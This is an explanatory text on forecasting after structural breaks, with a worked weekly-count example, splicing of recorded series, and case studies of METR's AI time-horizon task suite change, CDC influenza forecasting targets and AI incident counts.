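# Forecasting after a structural break: testing accuracy on the new data and deciding when to retune

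## Forecasts, baselines and structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a data series. A break can occur when, for example, a statistics agency starts to count offences it used to leave out, a weather centre replaces the system that produces its temperature records, or a financial crisis changes how much households save. Forecasters fit their models to past data, so after a break a model may accurately describe a process that no longer exists. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) quotes three economists who already had this worry in October 1941, before the United States entered the war. They doubted whether the relations of 1935–39 still existed at all.

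An announced break is a structural break whose date forecasters know before the first observation it affects, because somebody decided on the change. Forecasters don't have to detect the break, but they still have to find out how it affected their forecasts.

### Errors, baselines and skill

The forecast origin is the moment when someone makes a forecast, using only the data available then, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the period being forecast. A forecaster who issues a new forecast every week moves the origin forward one week each time. The origin is easy to get wrong. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) describe a model that predicts tomorrow from a summary of the whole of today. Nobody can run it before midnight, so users who work from nine to five in effect get a same-day forecast.

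The error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Forecasters summarise errors by averaging either their absolute sizes (mean absolute error) or their squares (mean squared error). Squaring gives large misses much more weight, which matters after a break, when large misses are common. The meteorologists' guide *Forecast verification* includes a small data set of ten daily temperature forecasts, in degrees Celsius, with a mean absolute error of 2.8 and a mean squared error of 10. On the first day the forecast was 5 degrees and the temperature was −1. That miss accounts for 6 of the 28 degrees of absolute error but 36 of the 100 units of squared error.

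An error of 2.8 degrees is hard to judge by itself, because the weather is steadier in some places and seasons than in others. Forecasters therefore compare a model with a baseline, a simple forecast that the model must beat to be worth using. The no-change baseline repeats the latest observation. The seasonal no-change baseline repeats the latest observation from the same point in the cycle. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* gives the examples of using last January's figure to forecast next January and last Wednesday's to forecast next Wednesday. Another common baseline is the long-run average. Each of these baselines is the best possible forecast for some kind of series. For example, no-change is best for a random walk, where every value is the previous one plus new random noise, and the long-run average is best for a series that varies randomly around a fixed level.

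Skill is the proportional reduction in error that a model achieves against a baseline on the same data:

skill = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ baseline's mean squared error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a model as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a model worse than the baseline has a negative skill with no lower limit. In the temperature example, a no-change forecast exists for only nine of the ten days, since the first day has no predecessor. Over those nine days, the no-change forecast has a mean squared error of 27.7 and the real forecasts have 7.1, so their skill is 0.74. *Forecast verification* warns that skill can be unstable in small samples, and nine days is a very small sample.

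Some researchers compute skill from other error measures, so two figures are comparable only if the measure and the baseline match. The leaderboard in *TabPFN-3* (2026), for instance, uses absolute errors, scaled so that different series are comparable. Across 100 forecasting tasks, seasonal no-change has a skill of 0% by definition, and Chronos-2 has a skill of 35.5%. Chronos-2 is a pretrained forecasting model, a large model trained on many series and applied to new ones without fitting. The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of model. On the industrial data of *IND-Eval* (2026), the scaled error of plain no-change is 1.217 times that of seasonal no-change. A model with 1.1 times the error of seasonal no-change would have positive skill against plain no-change but negative skill against seasonal no-change.

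Baselines are often hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a finding that half of the forecasts in several businesses did not improve on no-change. *SynForecast* (2026) compared methods across ten combinations of data frequency and history length. A conventional statistical method had the lowest error in nine, and in two of those nine it was seasonal no-change. The neural networks were not tuned, which helped the simpler methods. Baselines did worse in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), where the method a marketplace company was using, seasonal no-change with a small adjustment for momentum, ranked twenty-third, one place above plain seasonal no-change. The best model, a neural network trained on all the company's series together, had an average scaled error of 0.806, against 1.100 for plain seasonal no-change. Forecasters cannot tell from such studies whether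 a given model beats a baseline on a given series, so they have to measure it, and measure it again after a break.

### What counts as a break

A process can be described by a few fixed quantities, or parameters, such as its average, the size of its random shocks, and how strongly one week carries over into the next. At a structural break, at least one parameter takes a new value and keeps it. A break in the average is called a level shift, or a location shift in econometrics. A break can also leave the average unchanged. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, mentions the sharp fall in the volatility of several macroeconomic series around the mid-1980s, the start of what economists call the Great Moderation.

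Three other things can look like a break on a chart. An outlier is one or a few odd values, after which the series continues as before. A trend is a steady drift. If the average climbs by half a unit every week, it will be 30 units higher after 60 weeks, but the rule "add half a unit a week" has held throughout. A change in that rule would be a break. A season moves the series up and down on a fixed calendar, so a high December is not a break if every December is high. In a break, the old rule, including its trend and seasons, stops applying and does not return. A break and an outlier look the same on the first day, so it takes time to tell them apart from the data alone.

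Machine-learning researchers have their own terms for these changes and use them inconsistently. Concept drift, in its broad sense, is any change over time in the distribution of arriving data, and a structural break corresponds roughly to its sudden kind, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, so a break may or may not involve one. Distribution shift, the loosest term, covers any difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it now receives, and a break is one possible cause.

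Terminology varies between papers. *CaDrift* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial data streams, uses "distributional shift" only for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. It also counts the change of seasons as recurrent concept drift, though an econometrician would not call that change a break.

### A worked example: the count that jumps to 130

An invented series is simple enough to carry every later calculation. An office publishes the weekly number of reports of some event. The reports average 100, and two rules generate them:

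this week's reports = 100 + this week's deviation

this week's deviation = 0.5 × last week's deviation + a random shock

The shocks are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The second rule is an autoregression, a model in which a series depends on its own past values. Its coefficient is 0.5, so half of any deviation from 100 carries over to the next week. The forecaster's model gives the best one-week forecast, 100 + 0.5 × (latest reports − 100). After a week with 120 reports, the best forecast is 110 for the next week and 105 for the week after.

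The model's one-week-ahead error is just the new shock, so its mean squared error is 10², or 100. The baselines' errors depend on the variance of the deviations, v. Each deviation is half the previous one plus a shock, so v = 0.25v + 100, which gives v = 133.3 and a standard deviation of about 11.5. If the forecast is always 100, the error is the whole deviation and the mean squared error is 133.3. The no-change forecast's error is the new shock minus half of last week's deviation, so its mean squared error is 100 + 0.25 × 133.3, which is also 133.3.

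| Forecast | Mean squared error, one week ahead | Mean squared error, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 100 | 125 |
| No-change | 133.3 | 200 |
| Long-run average (100) | 133.3 | 133.3 |
| Same week last year | 266.7 | 266.7 |

The model's skill against the no-change forecast is 0.25 one week ahead and 0.375 two weeks ahead. Against the long-run average, its skill falls from 0.25 one week ahead to about 0.06 two weeks ahead, because the latest figure helps less at longer horizons. The same-week-last-year forecast does badly because this series has no seasonal pattern, so copying an old value only adds the old value's noise to the new value's.

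No-change and the average tie at one week because the coefficient is 0.5. No-change would be more accurate with a higher coefficient, and the average with a lower one. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, a study of weather-forecast scores, shows that the best weighted mix of the two is more accurate than either, so other forecasts have lower skill when scored against it. In the example, the best mix gives each a weight of one half, which is exactly the autoregression, so the model's skill against this baseline would be zero.

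The break comes on a date the office has announced, when the reporting rule changes, perhaps to accept reports filed online. The average jumps from 100 to 130, though the events themselves do not change. The coefficient stays at 0.5. For simplicity, the shocks also keep a standard deviation of 10, although a rule that recorded 30% more of everything would raise it to 13.

An office can change a form overnight, so the whole jump arrives in the first week under the new rule. Castle and colleagues note that level shifts in an economy usually take effect gradually and look smoother on a chart. Someone who missed the announcement could mistake the first new figure for an outlier. If the shocks are normally distributed, the old process would produce a week of 130 or more about once in four years.

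The example also shows why the machine-learning terms are awkward to apply here. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, list the replacement or recalibration of a sensor as a typical cause of covariate shift. That term fits when the sensor affects only the inputs. Here last week's count is the input and next week's count is the outcome, and the new rule raises both. After a week with 115 reports, the right forecast was 107.5 under the old rule and is 122.5 under the new one. Both the inputs and their relation to the outcome have changed, and Huang and colleagues note that these two effects are often impossible to separate in practice.

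### Refit, retune, respecify

A forecaster can freeze the model, keeping its parameters unchanged after the break, here the average of 100 and the coefficient of 0.5. The frozen model still takes each new weekly figure as an input, so its forecasts change, but it calculates them with the old formula. Many organisations work this way between scheduled updates. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) compares full retraining at set intervals with using the model unchanged in between.

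Refitting a model means estimating its parameters again on newer data. Suppose the forecaster always estimates the average and the coefficient from the latest 104 weeks, and she refits the model ten weeks after the rule change. The window now contains 94 old weeks and 10 new ones, so the estimated average is about 103. That is still almost 30 reports away from the true average, even though she refitted the model correctly.

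Retuning means choosing again the settings fixed before fitting, such as the length of that window, the learning rate of a neural network or the degree of smoothing. If she shortens the window from 104 weeks to 10, the estimated average is near 130. But ten weeks give a noisy estimate of the average and a worse one of the coefficient, which had not changed and could be estimated well from the old data.

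Respecifying means changing the model's form or its inputs. She could keep all 104 weeks and add an input that is 0 before the rule change and 1 after it. The model then has a separate average for each period and one coefficient shared by both. This suits the example because she knows the date of the change and has reason to think that only the level moved. If she knew less, this approach would be risky.

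"Retraining" or "updating" can mean any of these. In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) describe the usual routine as choosing the model's form and estimating its parameters again at every review. They argue that this may bring no practical benefit while requiring more computation and making forecasts less stable. Their argument is a reason to question redoing everything whenever something changes.

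Rossi shows that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. In one of her examples, a variable depends on a predictor, but the forecaster ignores the predictor and always forecasts zero. The mean squared error is then the variance of the shocks plus the predictor's variance times its squared coefficient. If the coefficient doubles while the predictor's variance falls to a quarter of its earlier value, the error stays the same despite the break. The forecasts can also get worse with no change in the coefficient, if the predictor becomes more volatile. Rossi advises people who care about forecasts to evaluate the forecasts rather than test the parameters.

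For the office's weekly count, that advice means answering two questions. Does the old model, with its average of 100, still forecast the new data better than a simple baseline? If not, should the forecaster redo the estimates, the settings or the model itself?

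## Changes in what is recorded and changes in the world

In the worked example, the events stay the same when the weekly count jumps from 100 to 130, but nobody could learn that from the weekly figures alone. A recorded count is the product of two quantities:

recorded count = events × share recorded

Suppose 200 events happen each week and the office hears of half of them, so the count is 100. The count rises to 130 if the office starts to hear of 65% of events, or if the number of events jumps to 260 and the office still hears of half. After a thousand weeks at the new level, the forecaster would know the new average to within about one report, but she still could not tell from the count alone whether the number of events or the share reported had changed.

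If she only wants to forecast next week's count, she doesn't need to know the cause, because the forecast is about 130 either way. The cause matters when she decides what to do with her old data. After a recording change, the old counts describe the same kind of events in different terms, and she can convert them. After a change in the world, they may describe a pattern that no longer holds. The cause also matters to whoever uses the forecast. A hospital needs more beds if it has more patients, but not if it has only started counting them properly.

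### What a new method can alter

The simplest recording change adds a constant. If the new form brings in a category that nobody counted before, at a steady 30 reports a week, the weekly average rises from 100 to 130 and the variation around it stays the same. If the new rule instead raises every count by 30%, the variation grows too, and the standard deviation of the weekly count goes from 11.5 to 15. A forecaster who allows for the higher average but not the greater variation will set her prediction intervals too narrow. A change in who reports can also alter the seasonal pattern. If a holiday region joins the count, the national figure may gain a summer peak.

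A change in publication timing is easier to overlook. Many agencies publish a first figure and raise it as late reports arrive. Suppose the new system publishes sooner, and its first figure is typically 10% short. If a week's final figure will be 130, the forecaster first sees 117. Even with the right new average, her model then forecasts 130 + 0.5 × (117 − 130) = 123.5. She fitted it to old figures that the office had already completed, so the fitting did not reveal the problem.

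A change of units, such as from minutes to hours, does no harm if the forecaster notices it, because the conversion is exact. Few other recording changes can be corrected so exactly. For example, when a weather centre replaces the system that produces its temperature records, the average and how much the readings vary can both change on the same day.

### Evidence from outside the series

The best evidence comes from an overlap period, when somebody measures the same weeks or cases by both methods. Statistics offices that redesign a survey sometimes run the old and new versions side by side on separate random samples, and they call the difference between the results a discontinuity. Parallel runs are expensive, and the estimates are often imprecise. If 2,000 people answer each version and about 20% of them say yes, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of 1.3 points,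 so a discontinuity of 2 points could easily be chance.

An office that cannot afford a parallel run can add an input to its model of the series that is 0 before the recording change and 1 afterward, as the forecaster could when she respecified hers. That input picks up everything that changed on that date, so it gives the right estimate of the recording change's effect only if nothing else affecting the series changed at the same time.

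A second series can help if it tracks the same events and is still collected in the same way. For example, if reported burglaries jump 30% while insurance claims for burglary stay flat, the reporting rule is the likely cause, provided that victims are as likely to claim as before. Documentation gives the date and direction of a change in recording but rarely its size. It also cannot rule out a real change in the same month. This is a common problem because agencies often change their methods when the world has changed.

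### Splicing two series

Splicing two series means converting the old one into the terms of the new one and joining them. Suppose the new rule records 30% more of everything, so that the true ratio of new to old is 1.30 and the weekly shocks have a standard deviation of 13. The office counts under both rules for eight weeks. The weekly ratios average 1.33, with a standard deviation of 0.085, so the standard error of their average is 0.085 ÷ √8 = 0.03. The estimate is therefore one standard error too high, and errors of that size are common by chance.

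The forecaster multiplies all her old weekly counts by 1.33, which gives her model an average of 133. Its one-week forecast is 133 + 0.5 × (latest count − 133), which is 1.5 too high whatever the latest count is. The forecast is 2.25 too high two weeks ahead and approaches 3 too high far ahead. The one-week mean squared error rises from 169 to about 171, an increase too small for anyone to notice.

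The errors matter more in totals, because they all have the same sign and add up. Her forecast for the next 52 weeks together is 153 reports too high. Random variation in that total has a standard deviation of about 184, so slightly unlucky measurement during the eight weeks of overlap has added an error nearly as large as a typical year's randomness. The error also distorts comparisons between the periods before and after the change. An average of 130 after the change, compared with a converted 133 before it, looks like a fall of 2.3% that never happened. Halving the standard error would take 32 weeks of overlap, and nobody can extend the overlap once the old method stops.

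A single ratio also works only if the new method changes small and large values in the same proportion. This condition failed for one well-documented series measuring AI, which had an unusually good overlap between the old and new methods.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tracks how long a software task an AI model can complete. Engineers do each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success:

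log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

The time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The log-odds are zero there, so the horizon is 2 raised to the power a ÷ b. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4. The paper defines the horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, so a new set of tasks defines a slightly different quantity even if no AI model has changed.

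METR made such a change in January 2026 and describes it in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It dropped 15 of its 170 tasks, revised 53 of the rest and added 73 new ones, for a total of 228, of which 102 were unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software.

An old AI model does not change with age, so METR could test old models again, whereas a crime-recording office cannot measure past crime again. METR retested 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the rest were no longer available, some would have needed heavy adaptation, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

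Because the tasks and the software had changed together, METR tested the effect of the software separately. It ran five AI models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Their horizons with the new software were between 0.65 and 1.34 times the old ones, and 0.94 times on average. On the new tasks, three AI models had almost the same horizons with either software. OpenAI's o3, for example, had horizons of 116 and 119 minutes. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the tasks and from chance.

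The tasks did not change every horizon by the same factor. METR lists old and new figures for seven AI models:

| AI model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
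| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.96, so a forecaster who used it to splice the series would have barely changed the old estimates and missed the main effect. Estimates fell for the older AI models and rose for the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 to 131 days.

The new figure lies just inside the old one's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is only weak reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two sets largely overlap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports 155 shared tasks and warns against treating the two releases as independent replications. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts this change in what it measures in order to have a better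 suite.

To estimate the trend since 2019, METR combined its new figures for later AI models with the old, unconverted figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not measured again. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the three earliest points are identical in both fits and fix the left end of the line. This method assumes that those three models would have the same horizons on both suites. If the new tasks would have lowered GPT-3's horizon as they lowered GPT-4's, the true long-run trend on the new suite is steeper.

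Each version gives a different forecast. The next table extends each trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and has a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite and 320 on the new one.

| Trend | Doubling time (days) | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined series, since 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Old suite, since 2023 | 165.3 | 4.6 times | 22 hours |
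| New suite, since 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Old suite, since 2024 | 108.9 | 10 times | 49 hours |
| New suite, since 2024 | 88.6 | 17 times | 93 hours |

Switching to the new suite raises the forecast from 22 hours to 37. Changing the starting year matters even more, raising it from 22 hours to 49 on the old suite alone. Most of the recent acceleration in time horizons cannot be an effect of the new tasks, because growth on the old suite had already been tenfold a year since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, presented the acceleration, from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, as the main news of the January update.

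The usual uncertainty bands leave out the effect of which tasks are in the test suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend by resampling the AI models 10,000 times and states that the resulting bands do not reflect uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope would change if stronger engineers had timed the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without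 more data from METR.

The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot, which may be why GPT-4's figures shifted so much. This sensitivity is also a reason for caution about any trend that starts in that range, as the trend since 2023 does.

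On 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR switched task suites, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

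The interval around those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few hard tasks left. Opus 4.6 could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that Cotra counted as longer than eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and a measure with a ceiling stops recording improvement even when it continues. The long tasks were also the least well measured, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

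METR added AI models to the old chart until May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated measurement on 20 November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most of the human times are estimates, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal puts the horizon of recent AI models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 400 hours by November 2027.

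A working week is close to the 37 hours in the table and well short of Cotra's 100, but it is too early to call either forecast right or wrong on that basis. If the November tasks are harder than old tasks of the same rated length, the measured horizon will be shorter even if no AI model has changed, and if they are easier it will be longer. To separate the effect of the new tasks from AI progress, a forecaster needs results for each of the same AI models on both suites, as in January.

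Second-hand accounts can attribute a number to the wrong version of a trend. Newsroom America gives the original plot a doubling time of four months, but METR's original trend, from March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven. Four months is close to the January 2026 figure for the years since 2023. Comparing a doubling time of 3.6 months with four months instead of seven makes progress look slightly faster rather than about twice as fast.

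### The influenza forecasting target

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has organised an influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. Teams originally forecast the share of outpatient visits by people with influenza-like symptoms. In 2021–22 the CDC changed the target to weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, explain that it did so because the pandemic had altered when people sought outpatient care, and because the virus that causes COVID-19 was still circulating, which made the symptom data harder to interpret. No single ratio converts one target into the other, because the number of admissions per visit depends on how severe the season is and whom it affects.

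The new series had its own break on 2 February 2022, when hospitals were first required to report influenza admissions. That season's first wave ran from November 2021 to January 2022 and its second from February to June, so the data on the first wave come from hospitals that reported voluntarily. Comparing the recorded sizes of the two waves would therefore mix changes in influenza with changes in reporting. The evaluation by Mathis and colleagues avoids this problem because the first week it scores ended on 26 February.

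Six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 beat it in 2022–23. Experience with the new target may have helped, but the seasons also differed, with weekly admissions peaking at 26,600 in early December 2022. The set of models had changed too, and only 13 groups had eligible forecasts in both seasons.

By autumn 2023 the new series contained only one season with a normal influenza pattern, because its first two years fell in the pandemic. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore added two longer series. The first was the rate of confirmed influenza admissions at selected hospitals. The paper scaled each season up by a factor based on the CDC's estimates of the cases that testing had missed, which amounts to dividing the recorded count by the share recorded. The factors were mostly larger in earlier seasons, so the raw series would have overstated growth. For the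 second series, the paper multiplied the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness by the share of laboratory tests that were positive for influenza, to remove patients with other diseases.

They trained part of their forecasting system on all three series together instead of splicing them into one, so they needed no fixed ratio between visits and admissions. Their entry was the most accurate in the 2023–24 challenge.

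Hospitals' duty to report admissions lapsed at the end of April 2024 and returned on 1 November. National totals for the months between include only hospitals that kept reporting voluntarily. Influenza admissions also decline in those months, so a forecaster cannot tell from the totals alone how much of a drop is due to the season and how much to missing hospitals. The forecaster can compare only hospitals that reported throughout, or leave those weeks out when fitting the model, as Ray and colleagues did with the pandemic seasons for a different reason.

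### Counts of AI incidents

Databases of AI incidents draw largely on press reports, and their totals have risen as AI has spread. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, list what can drive such a rise: more harmful events per unit of use, more use, or more reporting. The identity gains a term:

recorded incidents = amount of use × events per unit of use × share recorded

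California has a second, independent set of data on self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads there must report collisions to the state, which also has records of the miles driven. The AI Incident Database held 75 self-driving incidents for July 2014 to February 2025. They were added with an average delay of 170 days, and 57% of months had no incidents. Abraham and colleagues compared the two sources and concluded that statistical models of such counts are inadequate for determining risk without expert judgement.

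The researchers had no compulsory record to compare with for fraud using deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. They estimated how much people used deepfake programs from the number of users who had bookmarked the main ones on the code-sharing site GitHub, and adjusted for public attention using Google search interest. Someone who extrapolates the raw number of deepfake incidents is forecasting press attention along with the fraud.

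## Why forecasts fail after a break

Suppose the average weekly count jumps from 100 to 130, but the forecaster doesn't update her model, which still forecasts 100 + 0.5 × (latest count − 100). The size of her errors depends on how many weeks have passed since the jump.

### The first weeks under the new rule

She forecasts the first week from the last count under the old rule. That count averages 100, so the model forecasts about 100. The office then publishes about 130. Mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance around it, here 30² + 100 = 1,000. The no-change baseline is slightly worse, at 30² + 133 = 1,033. Every method that relies on the old counts alone misses by 30 on average that week, and only outside evidence, such as an overlap period, could have prevented this.

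In the second week the latest count averages 130. No-change repeats it, so its average error returns to zero and its mean squared error to 133. The frozen model treats the 130 as a deviation of 30 from a normal level of 100, half of which should disappear by next week. It forecasts 115:

average error = (1 − 0.5) × 30 = 15

The forecast's mean squared error is therefore 15² + 100 = 325, and it stays there because the formula never changes. Skill against the no-change forecast falls from 0.25 to 1 − 325 ÷ 133.3, or about −1.4.

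The forecasts also get the direction of change wrong. After a week with 120 reports, which is low for the new rule, the count will rise to 125 on average, but the frozen model forecasts a fall to 110. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, writes that after a shift, the forecasts of such models tend to move in the opposite direction to the data.

A smaller jump might have left the model ahead. It loses its lead over no-change once the square of half the shift exceeds 33.3, the gap between 133.3 and 100. Half the shift must then be more than 5.8, and the whole shift more than about 11.5. That is also the standard deviation of the weekly count, and the match is no accident. For a carry-over coefficient ρ and shocks with variance σ², the two mean squared errors are:

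frozen model = σ² + (1 − ρ)² × shift²

no-change = 2σ² ÷ (1 + ρ)

The two mean squared errors are equal when shift² equals the variance of the series, σ² ÷ (1 − ρ²). So for any autoregression of this kind, no-change gives the better one-week forecast when the level shifts by more than one standard deviation of the series. How much better depends on the coefficient. If the coefficient were 0.9, the frozen model would miss by only 3 on average, and its mean squared error would be 109, against 105 for no-change.

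The frozen model's errors grow with the horizon because its forecasts return further towards the old average. Two weeks ahead, the average miss is 22.5 and the mean squared error is 631, compared with 200 for a no-change forecast. Two months ahead, the average miss is almost the full 30.

### Seven sources of forecast error

A level shift is only one possible source of forecast error. Clements and Hendry's *Forecasting with Breaks* (2006) divides the error into its possible sources, and their later chapter, *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), explains the seven main ones in words. For each source, they ask whether the error it causes averages zero. If it does, the forecasts become less precise, but if it doesn't, they are consistently too high or consistently too low.

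The table gives an example of each source for one-week forecasts of the weekly count. As before, a positive average error means the forecasts were too low on average.

| Source of error | Example in the weekly count | Average error | Added to mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run average shifts | 100 becomes 130 (second week on) | 15 | 225 |
| The dynamics change | Coefficient goes from 0.5 to 0.8, average stays 100 | 0 | 25 |
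| The model had the wrong average from the start | Model uses 110 instead of 100 | −5 | 25 |
| The model has the wrong dynamics | Model ignores the carry-over and always forecasts 100 | 0 | 33 |
| The latest figure is wrong | First published count is 10% short | 5 | 25 |
| Estimation from limited data | Average and coefficient estimated from 104 weeks | about 0 | about 2 |
| The new shock | Cannot be forecast | 0 | (the original 100) |

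The sizes are invented, so the last column could look different, but the zeros do not depend on them. A wrong or outdated coefficient multiplies last week's deviation from the average, which is above zero as often as below it, so the errors cancel over time.

### Why shifts in the average do most of the harm

Clements and Hendry conclude from several premises that unanticipated level shifts are the main cause of forecast failure, by which they mean a marked deterioration from the model's earlier performance.

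One reason forecasts fail after a break is that the model pulls them back towards a fixed long-run average. Most models that economists use do this. Castle and colleagues' 2016 overview lists ordinary regressions and vector autoregressions, in which several series depend on each other's past, among them. All of these models keep correcting towards the old average, however far the new one is from it, until somebody changes the estimate.

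Apart from errors in the mean, forecasting mistakes multiply terms that average zero. Castle and colleagues show this by writing each input as a deviation from its own mean. Leaving out an input makes forecasts less accurate, but they stay unbiased because the omitted deviations average zero.

The argument also assumes that the model's past errors already include the effect of its flaws. For example, a forecaster who ignores the carry-over and always forecasts 100 has a mean squared error of 133 both while she fits the model and afterwards. Failure here means that accuracy gets worse, so a model can be poor, as hers is, without failing.

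Finally, shifts in the average must be large compared with other changes. Hendry supports this partly by comparing growth rates with long-run ratios. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year grows by about 0.6% a quarter, so even doubling its growth rate adds only about 0.6% to a quarterly forecast error. The long-run ratio of money holdings to spending has no such limit. In his illustration, based on British data, the log of this ratio shifts by 0.5 and the model corrects a tenth of any gap each period. The forecasts then miss by 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%, compared with a typical error of 1.5%.

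### Where the argument breaks down

The most important exception concerns changed dynamics. The table assumed that the coefficient could change while the average stayed at 100. But the rule for the weekly count can also be written as:

this week's reports = 50 + 0.5 × last week's reports + a random shock

If the coefficient rises to 0.6 and the constant stays at 50, the long-run average becomes 50 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 125. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this change in the average an induced shift. The frozen model misses by 10 in the first week and eventually by 12.5, and its mean squared error rises to about 258. Changed dynamics can therefore be nearly harmless or almost as bad as a level shift, depending on what else stays fixed, and the forecaster has to find out which case applies to her own series.

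A break can also make misspecification harmful. Omitting an input from a model causes no lasting bias in the forecasts while the input's average is constant. If that average shifts, the forecasts become biased, even if the relation between the input and the outcome stays the same.

Forecasts can also get much worse without any bias, as in Rossi's case of a more volatile predictor. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) covers outcomes that become more variable. Suppose the standard deviation of the weekly shocks rises from 10 to 18 and nothing else changes. The model's mean squared error rises to 324, about the same as after the level shift. But the no-change baseline's error rises to 432, so the model's skill is still 0.25. The average and coefficient haven't changed, so the forecaster has no better values to switch to. A detected failure is therefore not necessarily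 a reason to abandon a model, as *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) warns.

A model with visibly wrong parameters can also forecast well. Castle, Doornik and Hendry fitted a simple autoregression to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which include the record fall during the first lockdown. The model described those two years very badly but forecast 2021 and the first half of 2022 well. When they added seven inputs marking the sudden changes of 2020, the model fitted the data closely but forecast very badly.

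Their explanation for the simple model's success is that an unmodelled shift inside the fitting period pushes the estimated coefficient towards 1, which turns the model into something close to no-change. The weekly count shows the effect. If the forecaster fits her autoregression to a long window, half of it from before the rule change and half from after, she gets an average of 115 and a coefficient of about 0.81. Both are wrong. Yet the mean squared error on new data is about 121, because with so high a coefficient the average hardly matters. (How to choose such a window is a separate problem, taken up later.)

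Clements and Hendry's argument also assumes that the process is constant until it changes at or near the forecast origin. They acknowledge that gradual drift in the parameters does not fit this assumption well.

### Adding the latest error back

Economic forecasters added a model's recent error to its next forecast long before they had a theory of why this helped. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that people called these additions "con adjustments" in the 1960s. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, explains that the additions are pointless if the model is correct but offset the bias when a long-run average has shifted.

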